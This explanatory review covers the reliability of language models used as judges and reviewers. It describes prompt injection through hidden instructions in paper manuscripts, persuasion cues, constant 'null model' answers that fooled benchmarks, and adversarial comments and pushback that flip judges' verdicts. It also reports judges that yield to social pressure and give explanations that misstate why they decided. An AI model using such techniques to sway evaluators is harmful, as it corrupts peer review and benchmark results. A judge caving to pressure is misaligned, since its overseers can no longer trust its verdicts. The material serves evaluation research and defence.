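The standard correction can be worse than using no judge. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, on Chatbot Arena votes. For each judge, the same number of human labels used alone would have given a more precise estimate than the correction did. According to their formula, if a judge's two error rates are equal, both must be below about 15% for the correction to beat human labels alone.

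### When the judge or the text changes

Replacing a judge with a newer version also makes its old error rates invalid. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open models score the same machine learning research proposals. The new Qwen was more lenient by about 0.3 standard deviations. The new Gemma was stricter on a specially chosen set of proposals, but the difference was small and uncertain on the wider collection.

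The update from Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 was far worse. The new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of the top-scoring 30% changed. The numerical score had become useless, but the written comments were still specific to each proposal, and the lists of defects still distinguished good proposals from flawed ones. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning partly restored the spread of scores.

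A newer judge isn't necessarily more accurate. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested four successive MiniMax models on four sets of judgments and found no reliable improvement from one release to the next.

Zhang and Yang propose testing a new judge with about 200 calls before it goes into use. If most of its scores are identical, the developers should withhold it. If its rankings differ from the old judge's by more than repeated runs of the same version differ from each other, they should rescore everything or keep the old judge. If only the average score has changed, they can convert the scores. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, the test indicated that the scores should be converted. On the wider collection, the two versions disagreed in 33% of cases about whether a proposal passed, and converting the scores reduced this to 19%. The judges were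 rating quality, so verdicts on truth may shift by a different amount.

When developers change judges, they can run the new judge on the same human-labeled answers and calculate its error rates without paying for more labels. *Who Drifted* (2026) reuses a fixed set of human-labeled items to tell whether a change in score came from a change in the judge or in the system.

But a fixed set can't show how the judge handles new kinds of text. In a hypothetical case based on the solar cell figures, the true accuracy is still 20.4% and the false rejection rate is still 30.7%, but the answers are now worded to get the judge to accept them, which raises the false acceptance rate from 11.1% to 40%. The judge marks 46% of the answers correct. Its error rates on the old labeled answers haven't changed, so the developers apply the old correction and report an accuracy of about 60%.

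Labeling some of the new answers would reveal the problem and bring the estimate back to about 20%, but the estimate would be much less precise because the denominator has fallen from 0.582 to 0.293. With 100 labels of each kind, the margin of error grows from about 9 points to about 27.

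## Phrases and tone that raise a score

An author can raise an answer's score without making the answer more accurate. Suppose a student calculates 17 × 24 as 398, when the product is 408. The student could add an order to the judge, such as an instruction to give full marks, or a cue, such as a more confident tone or a note that a math teacher has checked the work. A cue makes the answer look trustworthy without giving a reason to think that 17 × 24 is 398. An argument tries to give such a reason, for example by defending a faulty step in the calculation. Arguments can change verdicts even when the facts stay the same, but a good argument should sometimes change a verdict, so researchers have to test arguments differently.

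An order should never affect a verdict, because it contains no information about the answer. A cue should affect the verdict if it appears more often in correct answers than in wrong ones. A teacher's signature on the page would meet that test, but the student's own note about the teacher barely does, because a student with a wrong answer can write it just as easily.

### Hidden orders in manuscripts

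A judge processes its instructions together with the text, so it can treat an order inside the text as if it came from the person running the judge. Security researchers call this prompt injection. In March 2023, the researcher Arvind Narayanan showed that hidden text on a personal web page could make Microsoft's Bing chatbot give false information. Job applicants then hid instructions in their résumés to mislead screening software.

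Scientific papers were a natural next target because reviewers had begun to use language models. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) cites an estimate that language models may have substantially modified 6.5% to 16.9% of the review text at four AI conferences. In July 2025, reporters at Nikkei Asia found 17 manuscripts containing instructions to AI reviewers that were hidden from human readers, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*. All 17 were on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review.

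Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, repeated the search and found 18 manuscripts with hidden prompts. Ten contained a request for a positive review, three a request to recommend acceptance, and two both. The other three contained an outline for the whole review, with strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention. Lin found none on four other preprint sites. The true number is probably higher, since authors could add a hidden prompt to the version they send for review and remove it before posting the paper.

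Some authors defended the instructions as traps for reviewers who used AI against the rules. Lin rejects this defense because all 18 instructions favored the authors. An author setting a real trap could have requested something unhelpful to themselves, such as a review of a different paper. Many instructions had nearly identical wording, which suggests that authors copied them from one another.

### How conferences responded

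The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) found a handful of hidden instructions in papers it had already accepted for 2025. In a statement added to its *Publication Ethics* that July, the organizers called such instructions scientific misconduct. They had forbidden reviewers to use language models, but they said this was no excuse, because offering a bribe is wrong even if the reviewer isn't allowed to take it. They let the papers stand because the conference was about a week away. *Scientists hide messages in papers to game AI peer review* (Gibney, 2025) reports that authors planned to withdraw some of the affected preprints.

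The 2026 policy of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) treats a hidden instruction in a paper as attempted collusion. If the instruction leads to a favorable AI-written review, the reviewer is also responsible. *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025), on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, describes a conference that rejected a paper without review because it contained a hidden instruction, although the conference's rules did not explicitly ban such instructions.

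Conference organizers have since used hidden instructions themselves. For ICML 2026, they added one to every paper, telling any language model to include two phrases in its review, picked at random from a list of 170,000. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, report that this exposed 795 reviews by people who had used language models after agreeing not to. As a result, the conference rejected 497 papers because of their designated reviewers' conduct, not because of instructions planted by authors.

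NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, did something similar in 2026. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that this unintentionally led the computer scientist Sören Auer to reject a paper at first, because he noticed a hidden instruction in it and assumed its authors had put it there.

### How often orders work

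Shortly before the ICML 2026 submission deadline, the organizers tested whether leading language models would follow instructions to include harmless phrases. Most models complied more than 80% of the time, but a model that follows such an instruction might still ignore one to praise the paper.

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, tested hidden orders to praise a paper. Twelve models reviewed 898 papers submitted to three past conferences, once in the original version and once with a single hidden order added. Among the papers that each model had originally scored below 8 out of 10, the researchers counted how many rose to 8 or more, which they treat as acceptance level. The table shows seven of the models. Each range gives the lowest and highest figures across the three conferences.

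| Judge | Papers first scored below 8 | Of those, score rose | Of those, reached 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% to 97% | 7% to 13% | 0.3% to 5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 99% to 100% | 8% to 22% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53% to 100% | 9% to 13% | 0% to 8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13% to 44% | 73% to 74% | 63% to 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 14% to 48% | 74% to 79% | 63% to 71% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6% to 29% | 36% to 78% | 25% to 68% |
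| GPT-4o mini | 28% to 70% | 26% to 96% | 26% to 94% |

The developer mattered more than the release date. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, from May 2026, was the newest of the twelve models and among the easiest to mislead. A model's result could also vary widely between conferences. The same instruction raised 94% of GPT-4o mini's low-scored papers to a score of 8 or more at one conference and 26% at another.

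The last column somewhat exaggerates the difference between the models. GPT-5.4 scored nearly every paper below 8, so many papers needed a large increase to reach that score. Gemini 3 Flash scored far fewer papers below 8, and some of those may have needed to rise only one step. But GPT-5.4's scores seldom rose at all, so its harsh scoring cannot explain most of the difference.

The results for the 898 papers and the ICML test are compatible if some models have learned to ignore requests for praise but still follow instructions that look harmless. This is only a guess, because the ICML organizers did not name the models they tested. The reviewer's own instructions also seem to matter, since the hidden orders had no effect when Lin explicitly asked a model for a negative review or critical comments.

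A stable score doesn't always mean that a judge resists manipulation. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested several AI review systems on papers with text inserted to influence them. AgentReview's scores hardly changed, but it gives most papers between 4 and 6 anyway. The researchers' own system had the smallest average change when a separate model scored the reviews, but the scores of individual papers could still change a lot, with a standard deviation of 2.46 points.

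### Stock phrases and constant answers

An added phrase can also raise a score without being a readable instruction. In *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* (2024), Raina, Liusie and Gales found short phrases that raised the scores of many different texts when added to the end. Judges that scored one text at a time were easier to mislead than judges that compared two.

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) went further and tested a "null model", a program that returns the same text whatever the question. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark on which a version of GPT-4 compares answers, the best such text had a length-adjusted win rate of 86.5%, although it answered none of the questions. It imitated parts of the judge's input, which confused the judge about what it was comparing. Judges have also given high scores to near-empty answers during training.

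These results are mainly of historical interest because the judges date from 2024 or earlier. Still, they show that a judge can agree well with people on ordinary answers and fail completely on an answer that nobody would normally write. Models differed widely in the hidden-order test, so a phrase that misled GPT-4 may or may not mislead a judge from late 2026.

### Seven appeals in flawed math solutions

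The effects of phrasing and tone are easiest to study in mathematics, because a friendly remark doesn't change whether a calculation is correct. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used up to 100 questions from each of six math benchmarks, ranging from elementary arithmetic to university-level problems. GPT-4o wrote a solution to each question with deliberate errors in arithmetic, reasoning or notation. People checked that each solution followed a clear path to its answer.

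Fourteen judges scored the solutions from 0 to 5, first as written and then with an added appeal. The researchers tested seven kinds of appeal, each worded five ways. For four of the judges (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and two sizes of Qwen 2.5), they counted how often each appeal raised the average score on a benchmark. With six benchmarks, that makes 24 cases per appeal. The last column averages the published changes over all 24 cases, including those where the score fell.

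| Appeal | What the added text does | Cases in which scores rose | Average rise in those cases | Average change in all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Claims the judge has rated similar work highly | 22 | 3.55% | +3.2% |
| Reciprocity | Asks for fair treatment in return for effort | 23 | 2.34% | +2.2% |
| Identity | Links a high score to the judge's purpose | 20 | 2.33% | +1.8% |
| Authority | Claims an expert has checked the solution | 18 | 2.49% | +1.5% |
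| Flattery | Praises the judge's expertise | 16 | 1.21% | +0.4% |
| Majority | Claims most people agree with the solution | 11 | 1.41% | −0.7% |
| Pity | Mentions hardship and admits imperfections | 7 | 0.89% | −1.0% |

Hwang and colleagues conclude that all the judges were vulnerable, but the strength of the evidence varies. They counted any rise in the average score, however small, as a success. GPT-4o's scores rose in only 14 of its 42 combinations of appeal and benchmark, by at most 4.2%. Claims of majority support lowered its scores on all six benchmarks. They compared solutions containing an appeal with the unaltered solutions, not with solutions that had a neutral sentence added, so some of the smallest changes may come from adding any sentence at all.

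The evidence is stronger for appeals to consistency and reciprocity, which raised scores in nearly every case, including most of those with GPT-4o as the judge. Combining appeals had a larger effect. With Qwen 2.5 14B as the judge, consistency and identity together raised scores by 5.8% to 10.6%, depending on the benchmark, while neither appeal alone raised them by more than 3.4%.

The most extreme results came from the smallest models. A claim of expert approval raised Llama 3.2 1B's scores on one set of 40 competition questions by 53%, from 3.07 to 4.69. The same appeal lowered Llama 3.1 8B's scores on another benchmark by 13%. Above that size, larger models were not reliably harder to mislead, and appeals succeeded more often with Llama 3.1 70B than with the 8B version. The scores of the newest judge in the study, GPT-4.1 mini from April 2025, changed by between −4% and +3%.

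Most of these appeals, such as flattery and talk of the judge's purpose, are irrelevant to whether a solution is correct. The appeal to consistency is also false, because the judge had no earlier ratings to be consistent with. The reciprocity wordings are less clearly irrelevant, since they also describe the solution as clear and well organized. The judge had instructions to consider clarity as well as correctness, so it may have accepted the author's claim of clarity.

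Expert approval and wide agreement would be evidence if someone other than the author confirmed them, but a judge that can't check such a claim should give it very little weight. In the wordings that appeal to pity, the author often admits that the solution may have flaws, and an admission against one's own interest is usually worth believing. All of these solutions did contain errors, so a judge that lowered its score may have responded sensibly to the admission.

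Appeals also worked when Qwen 2.5 14B compared two solutions to the same problem. Without an appeal, the first solution won 36% of comparisons, the second won 41%, and 23% were ties. Adding an appeal to consistency to the first solution raised its share to 42%, while the second solution's share hardly changed, at 40.5%. The appeal mostly turned ties into wins, so it would matter most when two answers are about equally good or equally bad.

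### When a few percent matters

A rise of 3.55% is small, adding about 0.12 points to a solution that would otherwise score 3.5 out of 5. The choice of judge mattered far more. On the MATH benchmark, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the flawed solutions an average of 4.20 and GPT-4o gave them 2.92. That difference of 1.28 points is almost four times the largest effect of any appeal on any judge's scores for those questions.

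But a small change in the average score can change verdicts if there is a pass mark. Suppose the scores of flawed solutions follow a bell curve with an average of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 1, and the pass mark is 4. About 31% of them pass. If an appeal adds 0.12 points to every score, about 35% pass, so the false acceptance rate rises by about 4 percentage points. The additional passes are solutions that would have scored between 3.88 and 4 without the appeal.

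The average also doesn't show how the gains are distributed. A rise of 0.12 points could mean that every solution gained a little or that 12 in 100 gained a full point. The second pattern could change more or fewer verdicts than the first, depending on the original scores of those 12 solutions. Hwang and colleagues report averages, so their results don't show how many flawed solutions would have crossed a given pass mark.

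Small changes in score matter more when a judge rates nearly everything the same. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) compared two AI reviewers with human ones. The human reviewers gave clearly rejected papers an average of 3.4 and clearly accepted papers 6.8. Both AI reviewers, working from the text alone, gave every group of papers an average between 7.0 and 7.2, so their scores shouldn't be used to rank papers. If an appeal raised a score of 7.0 by 3.55%, the 0.25-point gain would exceed the gap between any two groups.

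Competition has a similar effect. An author who needs one paper in the top 10% gains from even a slight advantage over many close rivals, and adding the appeal takes no effort. If nearly every author adds it, the advantage mostly disappears, but their scores are all too high and anyone who leaves it out is at a disadvantage.

### Confident and doubtful wording

An author can also raise a score by changing the answer's tone. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (Dongryeol Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that judges penalize expressions of uncertainty but people do not, according to *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026).

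Well-calibrated people and models express more doubt when they are more likely to be wrong, so a judge with no other evidence can reasonably treat "I think it was 1932" as slightly less reliable than "It was 1932". Once the judge has a reference answer that gives 1932, the difference in tone should no longer affect its verdict on correctness. A judge that still marks down the first answer penalizes honesty about uncertainty, which readers may find useful.

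Tapwal and colleagues tested the opposite change, making a text more assertive. A language model wrote two summaries of a document, both with the same meaning, and the researchers rewrote one in a more confident tone without altering its facts. Five small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each then chose the better summary or declared a tie. The confident version's share of the verdicts rose by 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the judge. Padding a summary with redundant text had an effect of the same size.

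Telling the judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency increased the effect of the confident tone to between 8 and 14 points. The researchers suggest that assertive writing earned extra credit for qualities such as fluency. The effect nearly disappeared when the judge had to record its evidence before choosing.

Between 48% and 67% of the judges' explanations for their choices used language that matched the added confidence, according to an automatic measure. A judge may praise a summary as precise when it is only more assertive, and readers of the explanation would think the judge had found a difference in content. A plausible explanation is therefore weak evidence that tone did not affect the verdict.

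In another test, the judges first received false labels for the type of program that had written each summary, and then the true labels. The summaries stayed the same, but the judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts. This figure probably overstates the influence of the labels alone, because a correction may itself lead a judge to change its verdict.

The results may not hold for stronger judges. The summaries were meant to be equivalent, but without special instructions the five small models almost never declared a tie, so a slight difference in tone could easily decide their choice. Tapwal and colleagues also give no confidence intervals, so the smallest shifts could be due to chance.

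### Prestigious sources and paper-like format

In *Style over Substance?* (2026), researchers rewrote scientific papers in different styles while keeping the research the same, and had AI reviewers score soundness, significance, evidence and clarity separately. A clearer version may deserve a higher score for clarity, but not for soundness. In preliminary tests, changing the reviewers' instructions did not alter the direction or statistical significance of any style effect.

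The clearest measurements of how prestige and format affect models come from tests on research agents, which search for sources and write reports, rather than on judges. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) created documents supporting a false conclusion on each of 100 research topics. They varied the prestige of the institution named as the source and whether the document looked like a scientific paper, a blog, a news article or a social media post. They then added the documents to the search results of two research systems, each running on three models, and counted how many of the reports adopted the false conclusion.

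| Document | Average of six set-ups | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| Paper, high-prestige source | 61.0% | 54% |
| Paper, medium-prestige source | 57.7% | 46% |
| Paper, low-prestige source | 46.2% | 8% |
| Blog, high-prestige source | 53.0% | 41% |
| News article, high-prestige source | 44.0% | 34% |
| Social media post, high-prestige source | 37.5% | 28% |

No report from the six set-ups adopted a false conclusion when the researchers added no misleading documents. When they did add them, format had a larger effect than prestige in those set-ups, while the reverse was true for Google's Gemini Deep Research.

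Both cues are often useful evidence. Scientific papers usually contain more support for their conclusions than social media posts do, and a respected institution has a reputation to lose. An agent that ignored the source would make different mistakes. But a language model wrote these documents, including their stated sources, so it could invent a prestigious source as easily as a false conclusion. The format may also have changed the content, since a document in the style of a paper has room for methods and figures, and invented figures can look like additional evidence.

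A judge that checks a claim against search results would face the same problem, although its task is narrower. Zhu and colleagues gave every document to five models with web search and kept only those that all five recognized as misleading. Three of these models also ran the research systems. They could recognize the false documents when checking was their only task, yet often relied on them when writing a report. A judge with web search might therefore do better than the research systems if it checks whether the source exists and supports the claim, and worse if it accepts the document's description of itself.

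## Arguments that reverse a correct verdict

A judge can be right to change its verdict after reading an argument. Suppose a bakery promised to deliver a cake at 3:00, but the driver brought it at 3:40. A judge asked whether the cake arrived on time should answer no. If the bakery's records then show that the customer had moved the delivery to 4:00, the judge should change its answer to yes. A researcher who counted every changed verdict as a failure would wrongly include this one.

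JevOut, a method for changing a model's decisions, inserts sentences into the description of a case and may invent new details. Wang, Chi and Jiang (2026) tested it on three benchmarks in *Same Facts, Different Decision*, and it succeeded 125 times. In 99 of those successes, the inserted text contained new facts about the case, so the changed decision may well have been right.

### Comments that add no facts

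Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting what the added text may contain. They treat the correct verdict as the result of applying a rule, set by the question, to the facts in the case record. A comment that changes neither the rule nor the facts can't change the correct verdict. If a model was right before it read such a comment and changes its verdict afterward, the new verdict must be wrong, and nobody has to assess it separately.

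This kind of text, called a fact-invariant comment, may draw on general knowledge and interpret what the record already contains, but it may not state a new fact about the case, contradict the record, rewrite the question, tell the model which answer to give or claim official status. One language model wrote the comments, and a second, which didn't know the correct verdict, rejected any that broke these rules. The target model then saw up to ten comments per case, each labeled as coming from an outsider.

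The researchers took from argumentation theory four points at which a comment can act. The table applies them to the late cake.

| Point | What the comment does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Gives a fact in the record a new weight or meaning | The most telling detail here is that the guests ate at 5:00. |
| Inference | Adds a step that leads from the same facts to another conclusion | A cake is only late if the guests have to wait for it. |
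| Criterion | Offers another reading of the test in the question | In everyday speech, "on time" allows for some delay. |
| Alternative | Presents a wrong answer as the better-supported one | "Yes" suits a cake that was there for the meal better than "no" does. |

### How often the comments worked

The main target was Jev, a typed decision model from the company TypeSafe. Such models return only a probability, an option from a list or a score, so other software can act on their answers directly. Orders in the input rarely mislead Jev. They steered only 1.8% of its decisions to the attacker's target in an earlier test that Wang and colleagues cite.

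The researchers used 100 questions from each of three benchmarks and attacked only those that Jev initially answered correctly. They counted a flip only if the answer moved past the boundary between two verdicts by at least a tenth of the scale. GPT-6.1 Sol, which had no part in producing the comments, then checked every successful comment for new facts and other violations.

| Task | Correct at first | Flipped | Confirmed by the check |
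|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no question about a passage | 91 | 20 (22.0%) | 16 (17.6%) |
| Question about a long narrative | 67 | 44 (65.7%) | 40 (59.7%) |
| Rating how positive a review is | 58 | 11 (19.0%) | 9 (15.5%) |
| All | 216 | 75 (34.7%) | 65 (30.1%) |

Chance explains very few of these reversals. Adding a neutral note changed 1.4% of the verdicts, the same share as asking again with no added text. When the researchers repeated each of the 75 successful attacks five more times, 72 worked every time.

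The narratives were probably easier to exploit because no single sentence settles the answer. For a yes/no question, the passage often contains a sentence that does, and a comment has to argue against it. The argument itself may also have mattered less on the narratives. A note that merely gave an outsider's opinion in favor of a wrong answer flipped half of the verdicts on the narratives but none on the yes/no questions.

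The comments flipped 47% to 67% of the correct decisions made by five other typed decision models, compared with 15% to 31% of Jev's on the same questions. These rates include any flips that the independent check would have rejected, and they come from small models, the largest with 9 billion parameters.

The figures for Jev are not an upper limit, because a small model with 12 billion parameters wrote the comments. On a subset of 59 questions, using a stronger model, GPT-6 Luna, to write them raised the share of confirmed flips from 34% to 58%. It is less clear whether the results carry over to chat models that reason in writing before giving a verdict, since Wang and colleagues tested none.

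### Whether a new reading changes the question

A judge that accepts a comment's reading of the criterion is answering a different question, so its new verdict may be correct. For example, if "on time" can reasonably mean "before the guests eat", "yes" may be the right answer. This matters because comments on the criterion were the most effective, accounting for 62% of the flips that needed only one comment.

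Wang and colleagues allowed comments about how the question's wording applies, but not comments that replaced the wording. They repeated the attack without comments aimed at the criterion. This version reversed 15 verdicts on 58 questions, compared with 20 when all four kinds of comment were available. Most of the effect therefore remained, but the test was too small to tell how much was lost.

The test doesn't fully answer the objection, because the other kinds of comment can also introduce a new reading. For example, the comment that a cake is late only if the guests have to wait for it adds a reasoning step but comes close to redefining "late".

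Two graduate students audited a random sample of the flips, along with successes from two other methods. They never both flagged a new fact in the 30 cases from this attack. Across the whole audit, though, their agreement on whether the added text would change the correct decision was barely above chance, with a kappa of 0.08, or 0.14 after clearer instructions. Kappa can be low when one answer is rare, so they may not have disagreed often. But their judgments give little support to the claim that every flip is an error, which depends on the researchers' definition and the benchmarks' answer keys. That claim is most convincing where the question states a precise test. For example, if the question had been whether the cake arrived by 3:00, an arrival at 3:40 would be too late on any reading.

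### Plausible explanations for wrong answers

Many models give an argument for their answers. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how these arguments affect 14 judges that can process images. They used 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that models often misread. GPT-5.4 mini answered each question, getting 84 right and 96 wrong. The judges saw the image, the question and the answer, but no reference answer. The researchers changed only the explanation.

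| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Language models rejected wrong answers less often when the answers came with a plain justification (a drop of 12.7 percentage points), step-by-step reasoning (13.8) or deliberate persuasion (12.5). The average false acceptance rate rose from about 58% to 70% or slightly more. Persuasion did no better than an ordinary explanation. The researchers tried 41 persuasive techniques and found no relationship between how rhetorical a technique was and how well it worked.

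The judges also accepted more of the correct answers. With a plain justification, the average judge accepted about 12 more of the 96 wrong answers and about 9 more of the 84 correct ones. On average, the judges became more willing to accept answers but not clearly worse at distinguishing right from wrong. The changes nearly cancel out, so overall accuracy fell by less than two points. A developer who tracked only accuracy would hardly notice the change and would overestimate the model being evaluated, because the judge accepts more of its answers.

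The effect of an explanation depended on its content. An explanation with no details about the question made judges slightly stricter, and one taken from another question made them much stricter. Persuasive arguments also misled judges on questions they could answer themselves. Judges answered 70 easy questions correctly 93.2% of the time when asked directly, but persuasive arguments lowered their rejection of wrong answers to these questions from 84% to 77%.

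Open models were affected most, dropping about 20 points on average. Two proprietary models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation, although GPT-5.6 Luna became more lenient on a second set of images.

These explanations could misdescribe the image, so they were not fact-invariant, but the judges had the image and could have checked them. A model wrote equally fluent explanations for right and wrong answers, so a plausible explanation was weak evidence that an answer was correct.

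### Challenges after the verdict

Someone can also argue with a judge after its verdict, as when a user appeals an automated moderation decision. *Are You Sure?* (2023) was an early test of this. It had a model classify a text and then challenged the model's answer. *Jagged Judges* (2026) cites the earlier paper's finding that a single challenge lowered accuracy by 5% to 25%.

*Jagged Judges*, by researchers at Meta, tested nine models on 14 judging tasks, such as deciding whether a chatbot's reply was unsafe, whether a text was toxic, or whether a person or a machine had written it. The judges gave either one of two verdicts or a score from 1 to 5, which usually had to move at least two points to count as a flip. In the tests with fixed forms of pushback, the software asked the judge to reconsider, argued for the opposite verdict, presented an argument that a supposed expert had endorsed,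 or presented arguments from three supposed reviewers who all disagreed with the judge. It repeated the pushback for ten messages. In the most demanding test, another model read the judge's replies and wrote each new message in response to them.

The judges were stable when nobody argued with them. Repeating the question or making irrelevant changes to the input altered 2% to 9% of the verdicts, depending on the model. Averaged over the nine judges, the flip rates the study reports range across tasks from 25% to 71% under fixed pushback and from 62% to 91% against the persuading models. The 25% to 71% range matches the results for the three supposed reviewers on tasks with two verdicts. On tasks scored from 1 to 5, the same pressure flipped 19% to 66% of the verdicts.

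Verdicts were least stable when the models judged whether a machine had written a text, the task where the judge has the least to check. Averaged over all the tasks and forms of pressure, Grok 4.1 Reasoning changed about 19% of its verdicts and GPT-5 about 58%.

The range of 62% to 91% counts a verdict as flipped if any of three persuading models changed it. The average flip rate by the tenth message was lower, at 54.5% for two-way verdicts and 44.5% for scores. The researchers also chose borderline items for most tasks. On an ordinary sample from one safety benchmark, fixed pushback flipped 12% to 20% of the verdicts, compared with 18% to 29% on the borderline items. The persuading models flipped about 70% on both samples. Nobody gave human reviewers the same test, and they might also give way when three colleagues disagree.

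Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, found a similar contrast with two older judges, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which chose the better of two chat answers. Asking again changed 2 of 200 verdicts, and a neutral request to reconsider changed none. When a challenge argued for the answer the judge had rejected, 49% of the verdicts flipped. Challenges that cited disagreement among experts flipped 74%. The judges had reported a confidence of at least 70 out of 100 in every verdict, so their stated confidence did not show how easily the verdicts could be changed.

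A second version of this experiment suggests that the challenges unsettled the judges without persuading them of a particular answer. The researchers picked the answer each challenge would favor without regard to the judge's verdict, and 19.4% of the verdicts flipped. A lower rate than in the first version is expected, because about half of these challenges agreed with the judge. But the published figures imply that about 9% of the verdicts moved toward the favored answer and about 11% moved away from it. If the arguments had convinced the judges, nearly all the flips should have been toward the favored answer.

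In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), each judge saw the verdicts of six others and then decided again. When those six had a majority, 96.3% of the changed verdicts moved toward it. But every judge changed its verdict at least as often when shown fabricated opinions as when shown real ones. Asking the judges to decide again without showing them any opinions also produced most of the changes, so the other judges' opinions mainly affected the direction of the changes.

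### Arguments without social pressure

These challenges combine an argument with a social signal that somebody disagrees. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the effect of the argument. Each of seven models wrote arguments for the wrong options in 2,052 multiple-choice questions. The same model then answered each question in a new session. If it was right, the researchers showed it one of the arguments, with a neutral remark that this reasoning supported another option, and had it answer again.

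The researchers repeated the test with a note telling the model that it had written the argument in an earlier session. The table shows how often each model gave up its correct answer.

| Model | Anonymous argument | Described as the model's own |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.3% | 97.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.8% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 64.3% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 39.3% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% | 30.4% |
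| Gemma 4 26B | 23.0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 17.5% | 20.3% |

The range in flip rates, from 17.5% to 97.3%, comes mainly from differences between the models. The length of the argument had little effect on average, with flip rates of 48.4% for one sentence and 50.2% for ten. When the researchers exchanged arguments between models, the model being challenged explained 77% of the variation in flip rates, while the model that wrote the argument explained 12%.

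The flip rate also varied by subject. Averaged over the models, it was 20.9% in elementary mathematics and 80.8% in questions about moral disputes. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared yes/no questions with narratives. Models are most likely to keep an answer when they can check it step by step.

The models in this experiment were answering questions, not judging other people's answers. The result is still relevant to judges without a reference answer, because they often have to work out their own answer first. If such a judge gives up its correct answer after reading an argument for a wrong one, it will probably accept the wrong one. The models ran with their reasoning modes off and might resist such arguments better with them on.

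### When a judge should change its mind

*Certainty robustness* (2026) states that a challenged model should ideally keep a correct answer and change only a wrong one. A judge can't apply this rule directly because it can't identify in advance which of its verdicts are wrong, so it can only respond to what the challenger offers.

New facts from a source that the judge has reason to trust can justify a change of verdict, as with the bakery's records. So can an argument that identifies a specific error the judge can check. If a judge has accepted 17 × 24 = 398 and someone shows that the product is 408, the judge should change its verdict, even though the facts of the case are the same. Under Wang and colleagues' definition, this change would still count as manipulation if the correction came from an unauthorized outsider, because the definition depends on who supplied the text. They accept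 this drawback and suggest that an authorized reviewer pass on such corrections.

A change of verdict is harder to defend when it depends on something unrelated to the argument's merit. In *Who Flips?*, attributing an argument to the model itself raised the average flip rate from 48.7% to 55.7%, although the attribution doesn't make the argument any better. The same is true of endorsements from fabricated reviewers and unnamed experts, which the judge can't check.

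*Who Flips?* and the attack on Jev both start only from correct answers, so neither can show whether a model revises its answers well. A judge that never changed its verdict would get a perfect score on both tests, but it would be useless for reconsidering disputed verdicts. A fair test also has to include wrong verdicts and measure how often a challenge corrects them.

*Jagged Judges* found that, on tasks with known labels, 56% to 63% of the verdict changes under fixed pushback went from correct to wrong. The figure was 70% against the persuading models. The paper concludes that a judge's tendency to give way consistently overpowers accurate reassessment.

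The share of harmful flips is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because it also depends on how often the judge was right to begin with. Let $a$ be the share of verdicts that were correct at first, $c$ the share of those that flip and $w$ the share of wrong verdicts that flip. When there are only two possible verdicts, the harmful share of all flips is

$$\frac{ac}{ac + (1 - a)w}$$

If a verdict counts as correct when it matches people's preferences, the judges in Dutta and Moharir's results were right 68% of the time at first. They then flipped 45% of their correct verdicts and 54% of their wrong ones. Harmful flips, from correct to wrong, made up 0.68 × 0.45 = 0.306 of all verdicts, and helpful flips made up 0.32 × 0.54 = 0.173, so 64% of the flips were harmful. For a judge that flipped verdicts at random, the harmful share would be 68%. These judges did slightly better because they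 flipped wrong verdicts somewhat more often than correct ones.

By these figures, the challenges would lower the judges' accuracy from 68% to about 55%. To break even, the judges would have had to reverse wrong verdicts at about 2.1 times the rate of correct ones ($a/(1-a)$, where $a$ is accuracy before the challenge), but the actual ratio was 1.2. For a judge that is right 95% of the time, the break-even ratio is 19. A more accurate judge must therefore be better at telling good challenges from bad ones for the challenges to improve its accuracy.

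The same reasoning applies to *Jagged Judges*. If its judges were right about 70% of the time at first, a harmful share of 70% would mean that they couldn't distinguish good challenges from bad ones at all. If they were right more often than that, they had some ability to do so. In either case, open-ended challenges made the verdicts less accurate on average. Among the flips, corrections significantly outnumbered errors in only 3 of the 60 combinations of task, scale and pressure.

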